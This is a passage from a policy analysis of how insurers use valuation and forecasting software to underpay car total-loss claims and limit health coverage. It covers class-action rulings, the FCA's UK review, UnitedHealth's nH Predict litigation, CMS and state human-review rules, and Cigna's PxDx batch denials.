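A lawyer quoted in *Jury Finds State Farm Breached Contract to Pay Cash Value* (Cousins, 2025) said that in Arkansas it cost half a million dollars to work out what one such program was doing, and he put an owner's loss at about $600. Nobody would spend half a million dollars to recover $600, so owners need a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

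A court must first certify the class, which requires the issues its members share to outweigh those that differ between them. Drocton's *Property and Casualty Class Actions Quarterly Report 2025 Q2* (2025) describes a trend that strongly favoured owners until 2025. Then the Third Circuit reversed the certification of two Pennsylvania classes against Progressive in *Drummond*. The Seventh Circuit reversed the certification of an Indiana class later that month (Sellers, *Seventh Circuit reverses Progressive class action on auto claim payouts*, 2025). In September a divided Ninth Circuit also ruled for Progressive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Progressive Beats Class Action Bid in Auto Undervaluation Suit* (2025).

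In *Drummond* the Third Circuit accepted that systematically lowering Mitchell's figure would always lower the final payment. But Progressive had promised to pay each car's actual cash value, not to use a particular formula. If a car was worth $15,000 and the deduction lowered the software's valuation from $15,800 to $15,200, the owner still received $200 more than the contract required. Another owner, whose $15,000 car was valued at $14,400 after the same deduction, was underpaid by $600. A court would need evidence about each car to determine which owners were underpaid.

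This reasoning is sound for individual contracts, but it leaves a large total loss without a practical remedy. If the software's other errors are as likely to be too high as too low, an unjustified $600 deduction still costs 100,000 owners about $60 million in total. Statistics could establish that total even if nobody could identify the owners who had lost money.

The *Lewis* decision created an earlier obstacle. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires showing a real injury. After the Lewises objected to GEICO's first offer and sent in prices of other cars, GEICO raised its offer by $1,200 to $18,258. Together with the $886 that CCC had added, this more than made up for the $1,006 deduction. The Third Circuit held that the Lewises had shown no financial harm from the deduction, even though they argued that their car was worth $19,096. They might have received still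 more without the deduction, but the court considered this speculation. An owner who accepts the first offer may have a stronger case, but is probably less likely to sue.

Both rulings counted against Jessica Dinicola-Ortiz, who wanted to represent potentially tens of thousands of GEICO customers in New Jersey. Insurance Journal's *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey* (2026) reported in September that Judge Renée Marie Bumb had refused to certify the class. Each member would have needed evidence of what their car was worth and that GEICO had paid them less. Dinicola-Ortiz can still pursue her own claim, because she plausibly alleged that her car was worth more than the $16,572.47 she received.

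### Where owners have won

Owners do better when they can point to a broken rule without having to prove what each car was worth. The Lewises also complained that GEICO hadn't paid the taxes and fees for replacing their leased car. The Third Circuit let the class action over those charges go ahead because GEICO's files would show whether it had paid them.

A clear ban on a deduction works similarly. In *Jama v. State Farm*, which *Drummond* discusses, car owners argued that Washington state law prohibited any deduction for negotiation. If they were right, State Farm owed each of them exactly the amount it had deducted, so the Ninth Circuit let them sue as a class in 2024. It did not allow a class action over deductions for condition, which state law permits. A federal court in Washington later ordered State Farm to pay more than $54.6 million in two class actions over the negotiation deduction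 (Setty, 2025, *State Farm Ordered To Pay $54.6M Over Vehicle Valuations*). By April 2026, the owners were asking the court to triple an award of $38.3 million (Riley, 2026, *State Farm Auto Insureds Seek To Triple $38M Win At Trial*).

A jury in Arkansas reached a similar result without such a ban. State Farm had used valuations from another company, Audatex, which deducted a "typical negotiation adjustment". In June 2025 the jury found that this broke State Farm's contracts with 37,000 policyholders. The verdict form in *Chadwick v. State Farm* (Eastern District of Arkansas, 2025) defined damages as the value in the Audatex report without the adjustment minus the value with it. This formula is sound only if the rest of the report was right, which the Third Circuit refused to assume about Mitchell's software a few weeks later.

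The owners' lawyer estimated the damages at $30 million to $40 million, but the case settled for $15.6 million, an average of $489 per policyholder. State Farm had valued the car of Rose Chadwick, who brought the case, at $4,121 after deductions of about 9% from the prices of comparable cars. State Farm denied the allegations and had stopped using Audatex in October 2021, the month before she sued, according to Claims Journal's *State Farm Agrees to $15M Settlement for Underpaid Vehicle Claims* (2026).

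Progressive agreed to pay $48 million to settle a New York case over Mitchell's adjustment, or about 54% of the compensation that 93,000 owners said it owed them, plus interest. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the average payment was about $335 after legal fees and expenses. A judge gave final approval in March 2025, according to Mealey's *Progressive, Insureds Settle Actual Vehicle Value Class Lawsuit For $48M* (2025). Insurers have had less reason to settle on such terms since *Drummond*, which was decided four months later.

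Public prosecutors can sue without certifying a class. In April 2024 the district attorney of Alameda County, California, sued the insurers Progressive and USAA and the software companies Mitchell and CCC. According to the NAIC, the suit accuses them of using software that selects cars that aren't truly comparable and makes opaque deductions. An owner suing for breach of an insurance contract usually can't sue the software companies too.

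### How British owners got their money back

The FCA surveyed 12 insurers with about 70% of the UK motor market, and its *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024) reported that some paid less on average than trade guide prices. Like the regulators who examined Allstate, the FCA didn't look at individual cases. But the guide prices gave it an outside benchmark, so it could tell that some customers had probably received too little.

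Several deductions looked hard to justify. Some insurers took money off for ordinary wear and tear, which guide prices already reflect. Most deducted 20% if a car had been a total loss before, without considering how much the earlier damage had affected its value. Automatic deductions for assumed damage were especially unfair to careful owners.

The FCA also found that insurers sometimes made a low first offer and expected to raise it if the customer challenged it, even without new information. This resembles price optimization, because the payment depends partly on how readily someone complains. American regulators have objected to basing premiums on a customer's tendency to complain, and the FCA said that basing claim payments on it could be unfair too. The FCA said a first offer should be the insurer's best estimate of the car's market value.

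Most of the insurers kept no basic data on how often they raised an offer, by how much or why. Without this data, an insurer can settle with each owner who objects and never correct the valuation for anyone else.

The FCA's rules require insurers to handle claims fairly, and it expected them to justify their deductions with evidence about the particular vehicle. It could therefore act without proving what each car was worth. In June 2023 it published a requirement for Direct Line Group to review five years of claims and repay customers where appropriate. In August 2025 Admiral set aside £50 million for compensation.

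Later that year the FCA said insurers would pay an estimated £200 million to 270,000 motorists, or about £740 each. They had already paid £129 million to almost 150,000 people. Insurers contact the owners, so nobody has to hire a lawyer or file a claim. Owners have to rely on the insurer's calculation, but anyone dissatisfied with how an insurer handles a claim can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. If trade guides disagree significantly and the insurer's valuation seems unfair, the ombudsman uses the highest guide price unless evidence supports a different one.

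### The insurers' case for software

Two adjusters can easily put different values on the same injury, and a claimant's payment shouldn't depend on which of them handles the claim. The regulators who examined Allstate agreed that claims software can bring "significant benefits to the public in increased objectivity and efficiency". Colossus also makes adjusters collect detailed medical evidence, and it flags inconsistencies that can help them catch exaggerated or fraudulent claims. This matters to other customers because overpayments eventually raise their premiums.

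These are good reasons to use software, but they don't show that its valuations are right. A program can be consistent and still take an unjustified 4% off the value of every car. Suspicion of fraud can justify investigating a particular claim, but not lowering the valuation of every claim for the same injury.

State Farm told Cousins that customers can send in more information about their car or have an outside appraiser help settle its value. This helps people with a large dispute, but an appraiser's fee could use up much of what someone would gain by recovering $600. The owner also has to suspect that the valuation is too low before trying either option.

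### Records to request

An examiner should ask for records that allow a comparison with something other than the software's own output.

| Records | What to do with them |
|---|---|
| All past claims considered for tuning, with the reason for each removal | Fit the curve again with the removed claims included |
| The software's value, the first offer and the final payment for each claim | Compare people who objected or had a lawyer with those who didn't |
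| Overrides, meaning payments outside the recommended range | Count those above and below the range separately, and check who approved them |
| Court and arbitration awards, with the insurer's last offer before each | Compare awards with offers for injuries of similar severity |
| Advertised and final prices behind each car adjustment | Recalculate the adjustment with full-price sales included |
| Staff targets, bonus rules and consultants' reports | Check whether the insurer set out to reduce payments on valid claims |

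A low override rate can mean that the software is accurate or that staff feel unable to depart from it. Comparing payments before and after the software is retuned helps to show which. If retuning lowers a region's curve by 5% and payments there for similar injuries soon fall by about the same amount, while payments in neighbouring regions don't change, adjusters are probably following the software.

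Court awards can also mislead, because the cases that reach court are often those in which the two sides disagreed most. Awards well above the insurer's offers don't prove that its ordinary offers are too low. The comparison should also include claimants who lost. A better test is to draw a random sample of settled claims and have independent valuers price each one from the full file, without seeing the software's figure. If their values are higher on average than what the insurer paid, the examiner has evidence of systematic underpayment, even if the valuers are wrong about some claims.

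## Checking algorithms that limit health coverage

Health insurers often decide whether to pay before or during treatment, so a wrong decision can change the care a patient gets. A car insurer that underpays for a wrecked car can pay the rest later, but a patient who goes home too early may never make up the lost weeks of therapy.

The best-documented case involves nH Predict, software that forecasts how long an older patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group bought its developer, naviHealth, for $2.5 billion in 2020. The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they generally gain when they pay for fewer days of care.

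### How a forecast becomes a limit

Patients and families suing UnitedHealth say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the software forecasts how much function the patient will regain, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

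Suppose the database contains ten similar patients who stayed 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 33 days. Their average, 16.6 days, is a simple forecast for the next patient and helps a family that needs to arrange home care. But if the insurer had stopped paying for everyone after 17 days, four of the ten would have lost a total of 27 days of coverage, including 16 for the patient who stayed 33 days.

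If those shortened stays entered the database, the average would fall to 13.9 days, even though the patients were no healthier. Allstate's injury software could lower its own values in the same way. The length of past stays also depends on money. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," the physician and researcher Ziad Obermeyer told the medical news site STAT, in remarks reposted by the AI Incident Database. Some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the software learns from their stays too.

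A forecast becomes a limit when managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. According to documents STAT obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the projected days, then narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. For a patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. But STAT's summary of its series, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls this an "overall target", which suggests it applied to many patients together.

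A combined target still puts pressure on individual stays. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with forecasts of 15 days each, or 300 days in total. A 3% margin allows nine extra days, and a 1% margin allows three. If one patient needs ten more days than forecast, the other 19 stays must total seven days less than forecast for the manager to meet the 1% target. STAT reported that staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said she lost her job for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

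In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denied the allegations about the 1% target but didn't explain how it judged staff. STAT's documents are stronger evidence than a general denial, but they don't show how many patients left early because of the target.

### Who ends the coverage

UnitedHealth says nH Predict has never denied anyone care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly clinicians such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but not refuse one. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide using Medicare's criteria without relying on the software.

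However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue. This gives the forecast some influence even if no physician sees it. If each review had a 20% chance of ending coverage, 80% of patients would still have coverage after one review, but only 51% after three. The timing of reviews could therefore affect how long coverage lasts, though reviews are not suspicious in themselves, since Medicare requires periodic assessments.

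There is also evidence that a physician used a forecast. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters behind the series, obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before the payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day forecast when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. This case didn't involve UnitedHealth, and one case doesn't show how often this happened. But *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) describes a wider pattern in which physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

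KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients* reported that a naviHealth spokesman called the forecasts "estimates only" and that the company boasted on its website of saving insurers money. Savings alone don't prove harm, because some people stay in a nursing home after they stop qualifying for Medicare coverage, which requires that they need skilled care every day and can't practically get it elsewhere.

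An examiner could test the two accounts by comparing the date each patient's coverage ended with the forecast date. If the dates moved closer together when the target tightened from 3% to 1%, while patients' conditions stayed similar, staff were probably treating the forecast as a limit. The examiner should also look at patients who were recovering slowly when their coverage ended, because an average forecast is most likely to be wrong for them.

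### The Senate's figures

The majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and compared their denial rates for prior authorization from 2019 to 2022. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the staff's report, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care requests (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022.

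In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rate. Humana denied them at more than 16 times its overall rate. A ratio that high can result from a very low overall rate, so it doesn't show that Humana was the strictest of the three.

All three companies rejected the report. UnitedHealth said it mischaracterized the company's practices and ignored Medicare's demand for greater scrutiny of post-acute care. Humana called the report partisan and misleading, and CVS said it misrepresented how the company used prior authorization.

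UnitedHealthcare's rising denial rate needs explaining, but the figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. When naviHealth began managing this care in July 2019, it brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software. The pandemic also disrupted prior authorization in 2020, which may make that year a poor baseline. The post-acute figures also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. To isolate the software's effect, an investigator would need denial rates for nursing homes alone from before and after July 2019, along with the same rates from insurers that changed managers without adopting the software.

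### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He spent about a month inactive in a nursing home while the bones healed, then began physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid from July 1 to July 20, then ended coverage because it considered further days medically unnecessary. According to the complaint, his family appealed repeatedly without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023.

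His estate and that of another patient, Dale Tetzloff, sued in Minnesota that November, and more patients joined later. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that nobody had finished Medicare's appeals process and that federal law overrode the claims, all based on state law.

Judge John Tunheim ruled on both arguments in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals because, if their allegations were true, finishing was practically impossible. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got near the last stage, so no patient received the final decision needed to go to court.

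UnitedHealth mostly won on the second argument. Congress has given Medicare's rules priority over nearly all state law on Medicare Advantage plans, and those rules already require insurers to consider a patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Tunheim therefore dismissed five of the seven claims, including those under state laws against unfair claims practices. The ruling leaves these patients without the state remedies that other policyholders can use and makes them more dependent on federal regulators.

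Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about care. The court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. As in the Australian case over loyalty discounts, the plaintiffs can sue over a broken promise even though they can't sue over the underlying practice. But the claims are narrow, because UnitedHealth could win if physicians made the decisions, even bad ones. An insurer could also avoid similar suits by telling members that it uses software.

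The plaintiffs then asked for internal records. UnitedHealth wanted the court to settle first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split evidence-gathering into two stages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which she issued in March, set out what the company had to disclose.

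| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training for nursing home claims since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| How nH Predict works, its goals and its expected benefits | Its data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Expected savings on post-acute claims from buying naviHealth | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
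| Government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
| Its AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | |

These records should help show whether managers wanted staff to follow the forecasts. The staff evaluations may be more useful than the source code, because an ordinary forecasting program can still limit care if employees lose their jobs for departing from its forecasts. But without the data and rules, the plaintiffs can't recalculate a forecast or test whether it is too short for some groups of patients.

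The court later gave UnitedHealth until April 29 to produce the documents, some of them nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*.

The patients have since argued, in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians. If the court accepts overpayment as the measure of their loss, they won't have to prove how much care each member should have received. The need for that kind of individual proof defeated car owners' class actions over total losses. UnitedHealth invokes the filed-rate doctrine, a defence based on regulators' approval of its prices, which Allstate also raised in California. The patients reply that the doctrine shouldn't protect a practice the company never disclosed to the regulator.

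Elkins let UnitedHealth add this defence on September 1, 2026, and gave the patients until October 14 to submit their experts' evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The patients had until December 31 to ask the court to certify a class, but Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on September 18 that may have changed that deadline. By September 18, nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether nH Predict had replaced physicians.

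### What the "90% error rate" measures

The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused UnitedHealth of using a model that it knew had a "90% error rate", a figure many people have since repeated. The amended complaint bases the figure on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges, who hear later appeals. It makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for something they believe but can't yet prove. UnitedHealth denies the claim and says the figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

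Even if the 90% reversal rate were exactly right for UnitedHealth, it would describe only denials that someone appealed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, whereas a 90% error rate across all denials would mean that about 90,000 of the 100,000 were wrong.

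The 0.2% figure doesn't fit Medicare Advantage, because it comes from a study of Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Those plans mainly serve people too young for Medicare, and Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often.

Neither figure measures the accuracy of nH Predict, which forecasts days of care and doesn't issue denials. To measure its error, a researcher would compare its forecasts with how long patients needed care, as judged by clinicians who hadn't seen the forecasts. Comparing forecasts with actual stays would be misleading if the insurer had ended those stays on the forecast date.

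### What 100 denials are worth

The health research group KFF found that Medicare Advantage members or their doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023, and that insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 10 of every 100 denials on appeal.

Suppose each denial concerns ten days in a nursing home at $400 a day, or $4,000, and each appeal costs the insurer $200 to handle. The $400 rate is close to the roughly $372 a day that Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs, paid.

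| Outcome | Denials | Effect on the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appeals | 88 | Saves $352,000 |
| The insurer wins the appeal | 2 | Saves $8,000 |
| The patient wins the appeal | 10 | Saves nothing |
| Cost of handling 12 appeals | | Costs $2,400 |
| Total | 100 | Saves $357,600 |

The insurer keeps almost 90% of the money despite losing most of the appeals. If it lost all 12, it would still save $349,600. Making appeals easier to win therefore does little to discourage improper denials unless many more people appeal. A regulator could instead fine the insurer for each reversal, but in this example the fine would have to be about $36,000, or nine times the cost of the care, to cancel out the savings.

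The real savings are probably smaller. The insurer may have to pay for care at home instead, and if a patient deteriorates, it pays the hospital bill. The risk of that bill gives a Medicare Advantage insurer a reason not to send people home too early, although it may escape costs that fall on families or arise after a patient changes insurer. Some of the savings come from correctly refusing care that Medicare doesn't cover.

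Winning an appeal doesn't always restore care in time. Darlene Buckner needed rehabilitation after heart surgery in November 2023, but UnitedHealth refused to authorize it and she went home. She won her appeal the next day. According to the complaint, she then needed a new referral, reached the nursing home four days later and was back in hospital the following week. By UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict can't have contributed to this denial, because coordinators had stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023.

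Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, had metal pins in an immobilized leg and couldn't walk when UnitedHealth ended her coverage in September 2023. She won her appeal on September 27, but UnitedHealth had issued a second denial the day before. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. Her first appeal would count as a success in a tally of reversals, even though it got her only a short extension.

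Her appeals also show why KFF's figures may not fit the cases in *Lokken*. A patient refused prior authorization appeals to the insurer first. When the insurer ends coverage during a nursing home stay, the patient instead appeals to an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization. The share of patients who appeal and the share of appeals that succeed could differ considerably between the two processes.

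Appeals would constrain an insurer even less if it could predict who would file them. The Senate report describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore using AI to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw weak denials before they harmed anyone, or to deny care mainly to people who wouldn't object, much as a pricing system can charge more to customers who won't leave.

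### The denials nobody appeals

If every appeal reached the right result, KFF's figures imply that between 10 and 98 of the 100 denials were wrong.

People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate may exaggerate the overall error rate. But appealing takes energy, knowledge and often help from a relative or doctor, so someone who is confused or alone may have an excellent case and never appeal. A reversal also doesn't always prove that the insurer made a mistake, because the appeal may include medical records that the first reviewer never received.

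A random sample of all denials avoids the selection problem. The inspector general of the US health department used one in a 2022 report on 15 large Medicare Advantage companies. Physicians and coding experts reviewed 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, which is far below 90% but still about one denial in eight.

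The 10 reversals may include few of the 13 improper denials per 100, because the figures come from different years and some successful appeals rest on new evidence. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether appeals correct most errors. A regulator could find out by reviewing a random sample of denials each year and recording which patients had appealed. It could also draw separate samples for nursing home stays and for patients without family, where the error rate might be much higher than the overall rate.

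### Paying reviewers from the savings

In January 2026 Medicare began testing prior authorization by technology companies in its traditional programme, which had rarely required it before. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, some of which Medicare considers prone to overuse or fraud.

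Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. If the share were 15%, a company would earn $1,500 for refusing a $10,000 procedure that the patient then never has, and nothing for approving it. The payment would be the same whether the procedure was wasteful or necessary, unless an appeal, audit or quality measure showed that the refusal was a mistake.

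This incentive is weaker in one respect than a Medicare Advantage insurer's, because the company keeps only part of the saving. But the company doesn't pay the hospital bill if the patient gets worse, so it lacks one of the insurer's reasons for caution.

Medicare allows software to support a review but requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse payment. This requirement resembles state laws that require human review. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients keep their usual rights to appeal. A doctor can also skip prior authorization, but Medicare then has the claim reviewed before paying it.

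Resubmission may protect patients better than appeals, since the doctor has the records and usually wants to get paid. It works less well if the doctor decides that a $400 injection isn't worth the paperwork. Medicare could remove reviewers' incentive to refuse doubtful requests by paying them a fixed fee for each review, plus a bonus for accuracy in a random sample that independent clinicians check. Such a contract would probably save less money, because reviewers would gain nothing from looking harder for waste.

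Lower spending in the six states won't by itself show that the pilot works, because Medicare also cut its payment rates for skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026. Spending on them should therefore fall even where nobody reviews the requests. An evaluator should compare the six states with similar ones outside the pilot and count emergency visits, delayed treatment and later procedures among the patients whose requests the companies refused.

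## Requiring human review and internal governance

Medicare's pilot lets software support a review but leaves refusals to licensed clinicians. Regulators now favour rules like this, which require a qualified person to make or approve any decision against the patient, along with governance rules, which require insurers to document and test their own systems. Both are easier to adopt than a price cap because the regulator doesn't have to work out the right price or the right number of days in a nursing home. But an insurer can follow both and still run a system that works against its customers.

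### The Medicare Advantage coverage rule

Since January 1, 2024, a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary by applying Medicare's coverage criteria to the patient's own medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), still contained these requirements in July 2026.

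CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, allows them to use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but not to end coverage because of that prediction alone. Before sending a notice ending coverage, the insurer has to reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. If the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay and the patient still needs daily skilled therapy on day 17, coverage has to continue. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

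The memo also limits the standards that software can apply. An insurer may write its own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them free online with the supporting evidence. Because published criteria are fixed, CMS says insurers can't use AI to change them over time. The publication requirement may protect patients more than the review requirement does, because a family or doctor can compare a denial with the published criteria but can't see how carefully someone read the file.

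The rule's main weakness is the word "alone", because an insurer could reassess every patient on the forecast date and still press its staff to agree with the forecast. The CMS memo regulates the grounds for a decision but not the system's objective. CMS tells insurers to check software for bias before they use it, but the memo doesn't mention staff targets like naviHealth's or the savings an insurer expects.

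### State laws on who may deny care

California already allowed only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Senate Bill 1120 explicitly applied this rule to software from January 2025. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but it can't deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds. It must also take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances, rather than rely solely on group data. State regulators may inspect it, and insurers must periodically review how it performs.

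Several other states followed, with important differences in wording.

| Law | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Insurers must review their tools' performance at least every quarter |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying care on medical grounds |
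| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment |

Under a "sole basis" rule, an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick signature is enough, because the software was no longer the only basis for the decision. Arizona's wording makes that argument harder by describing what the doctor has to do.

State laws also leave out many patients. Medicare's rules override these laws for Medicare Advantage plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, generally prevents states from regulating the health plans of employers that pay medical claims themselves. Those plans cover most American workers who get health insurance through their jobs.

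All of these laws concern health care, but Florida legislators have considered bills that would require a qualified person to approve the denial of any insurance claim, including one for a damaged house. Such a law would do little for the car owners and injured people whose claims are undervalued by software, because their insurers pay them too little rather than deny their claims. To help them, the law would also have to cover reduced payments.

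### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

A system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, shows that requiring a doctor's approval can achieve little. In March 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis").

Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, each matched with the diagnoses for which it would pay. If a patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list for a procedure, the system marked the claim for denial. The claim then went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of these doctors said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

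Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. That is about 100 hours in total. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over the same period. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

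### Why quick denials pay

PxDx made smaller claims worth denying. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost about the same, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim.

Suppose Cigna receives 100 claims for $350 tests that don't match its list. An individual review costs $300, and so does handling an appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose also that every patient who appeals wins.

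| | Individual reviews | Batch denials |
|---|---|---|
| Payments avoided | $33,250 | $33,250 |
| Cost of reviews | $30,000 | Almost nothing |
| Cost of appeals | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Net saving | $1,750 | About $31,750 |

Requiring real reviews would therefore protect many patients with small claims even if the doctors never disagreed with the software, because reviewing most of these claims would cost the insurer more than denying them would save. It would do much less for patients who need expensive care, because an insurer that can save $4,000 by ending a nursing home stay will still spend $300 on a review.

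Cigna made a similar calculation in 2014, when it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. Cigna estimated in a company presentation that it would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It also predicted a "negative customer experience", but it added the test.

A slower review doesn't always correct a mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. The second doctor probably spent more than a second on the case, since the letter referred to those records. An outside reviewer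 overturned the decision seven months after the test.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said the system never prevents care, because the review happens after treatment. That is true of the treatment already given, but a patient who has just paid an unexpected $350 may skip the next test.

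In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial if they agree with it. It also said that they would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the test was necessary. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that an earlier company statement said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

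Cigna's best argument is that many of the denials may have been correct. ProPublica's figures measure how fast doctors signed denials, not how many of the 300,000 patients should have had their claims paid. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it was meant to stop care Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful. But Ron Howrigon, another former executive, doubted that the system was meant to approve claims, since Cigna had been paying them all before it was introduced.

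The human-review laws wouldn't stop Cigna from approving claims automatically, because they require a doctor's review only for denials. If the purpose of PxDx is faster payment, Cigna can keep automatically approving claims that match the list and have doctors read the rest.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The definition matters because a law that covers only "artificial intelligence" might not cover a simple list of procedures and diagnoses. CMS avoids the problem by counting a series of if-then rules as an algorithm, and California's law covers any "software tool".

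### The lawsuit over PxDx

Cigna customers sued the company in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors used PxDx and signed the denials.

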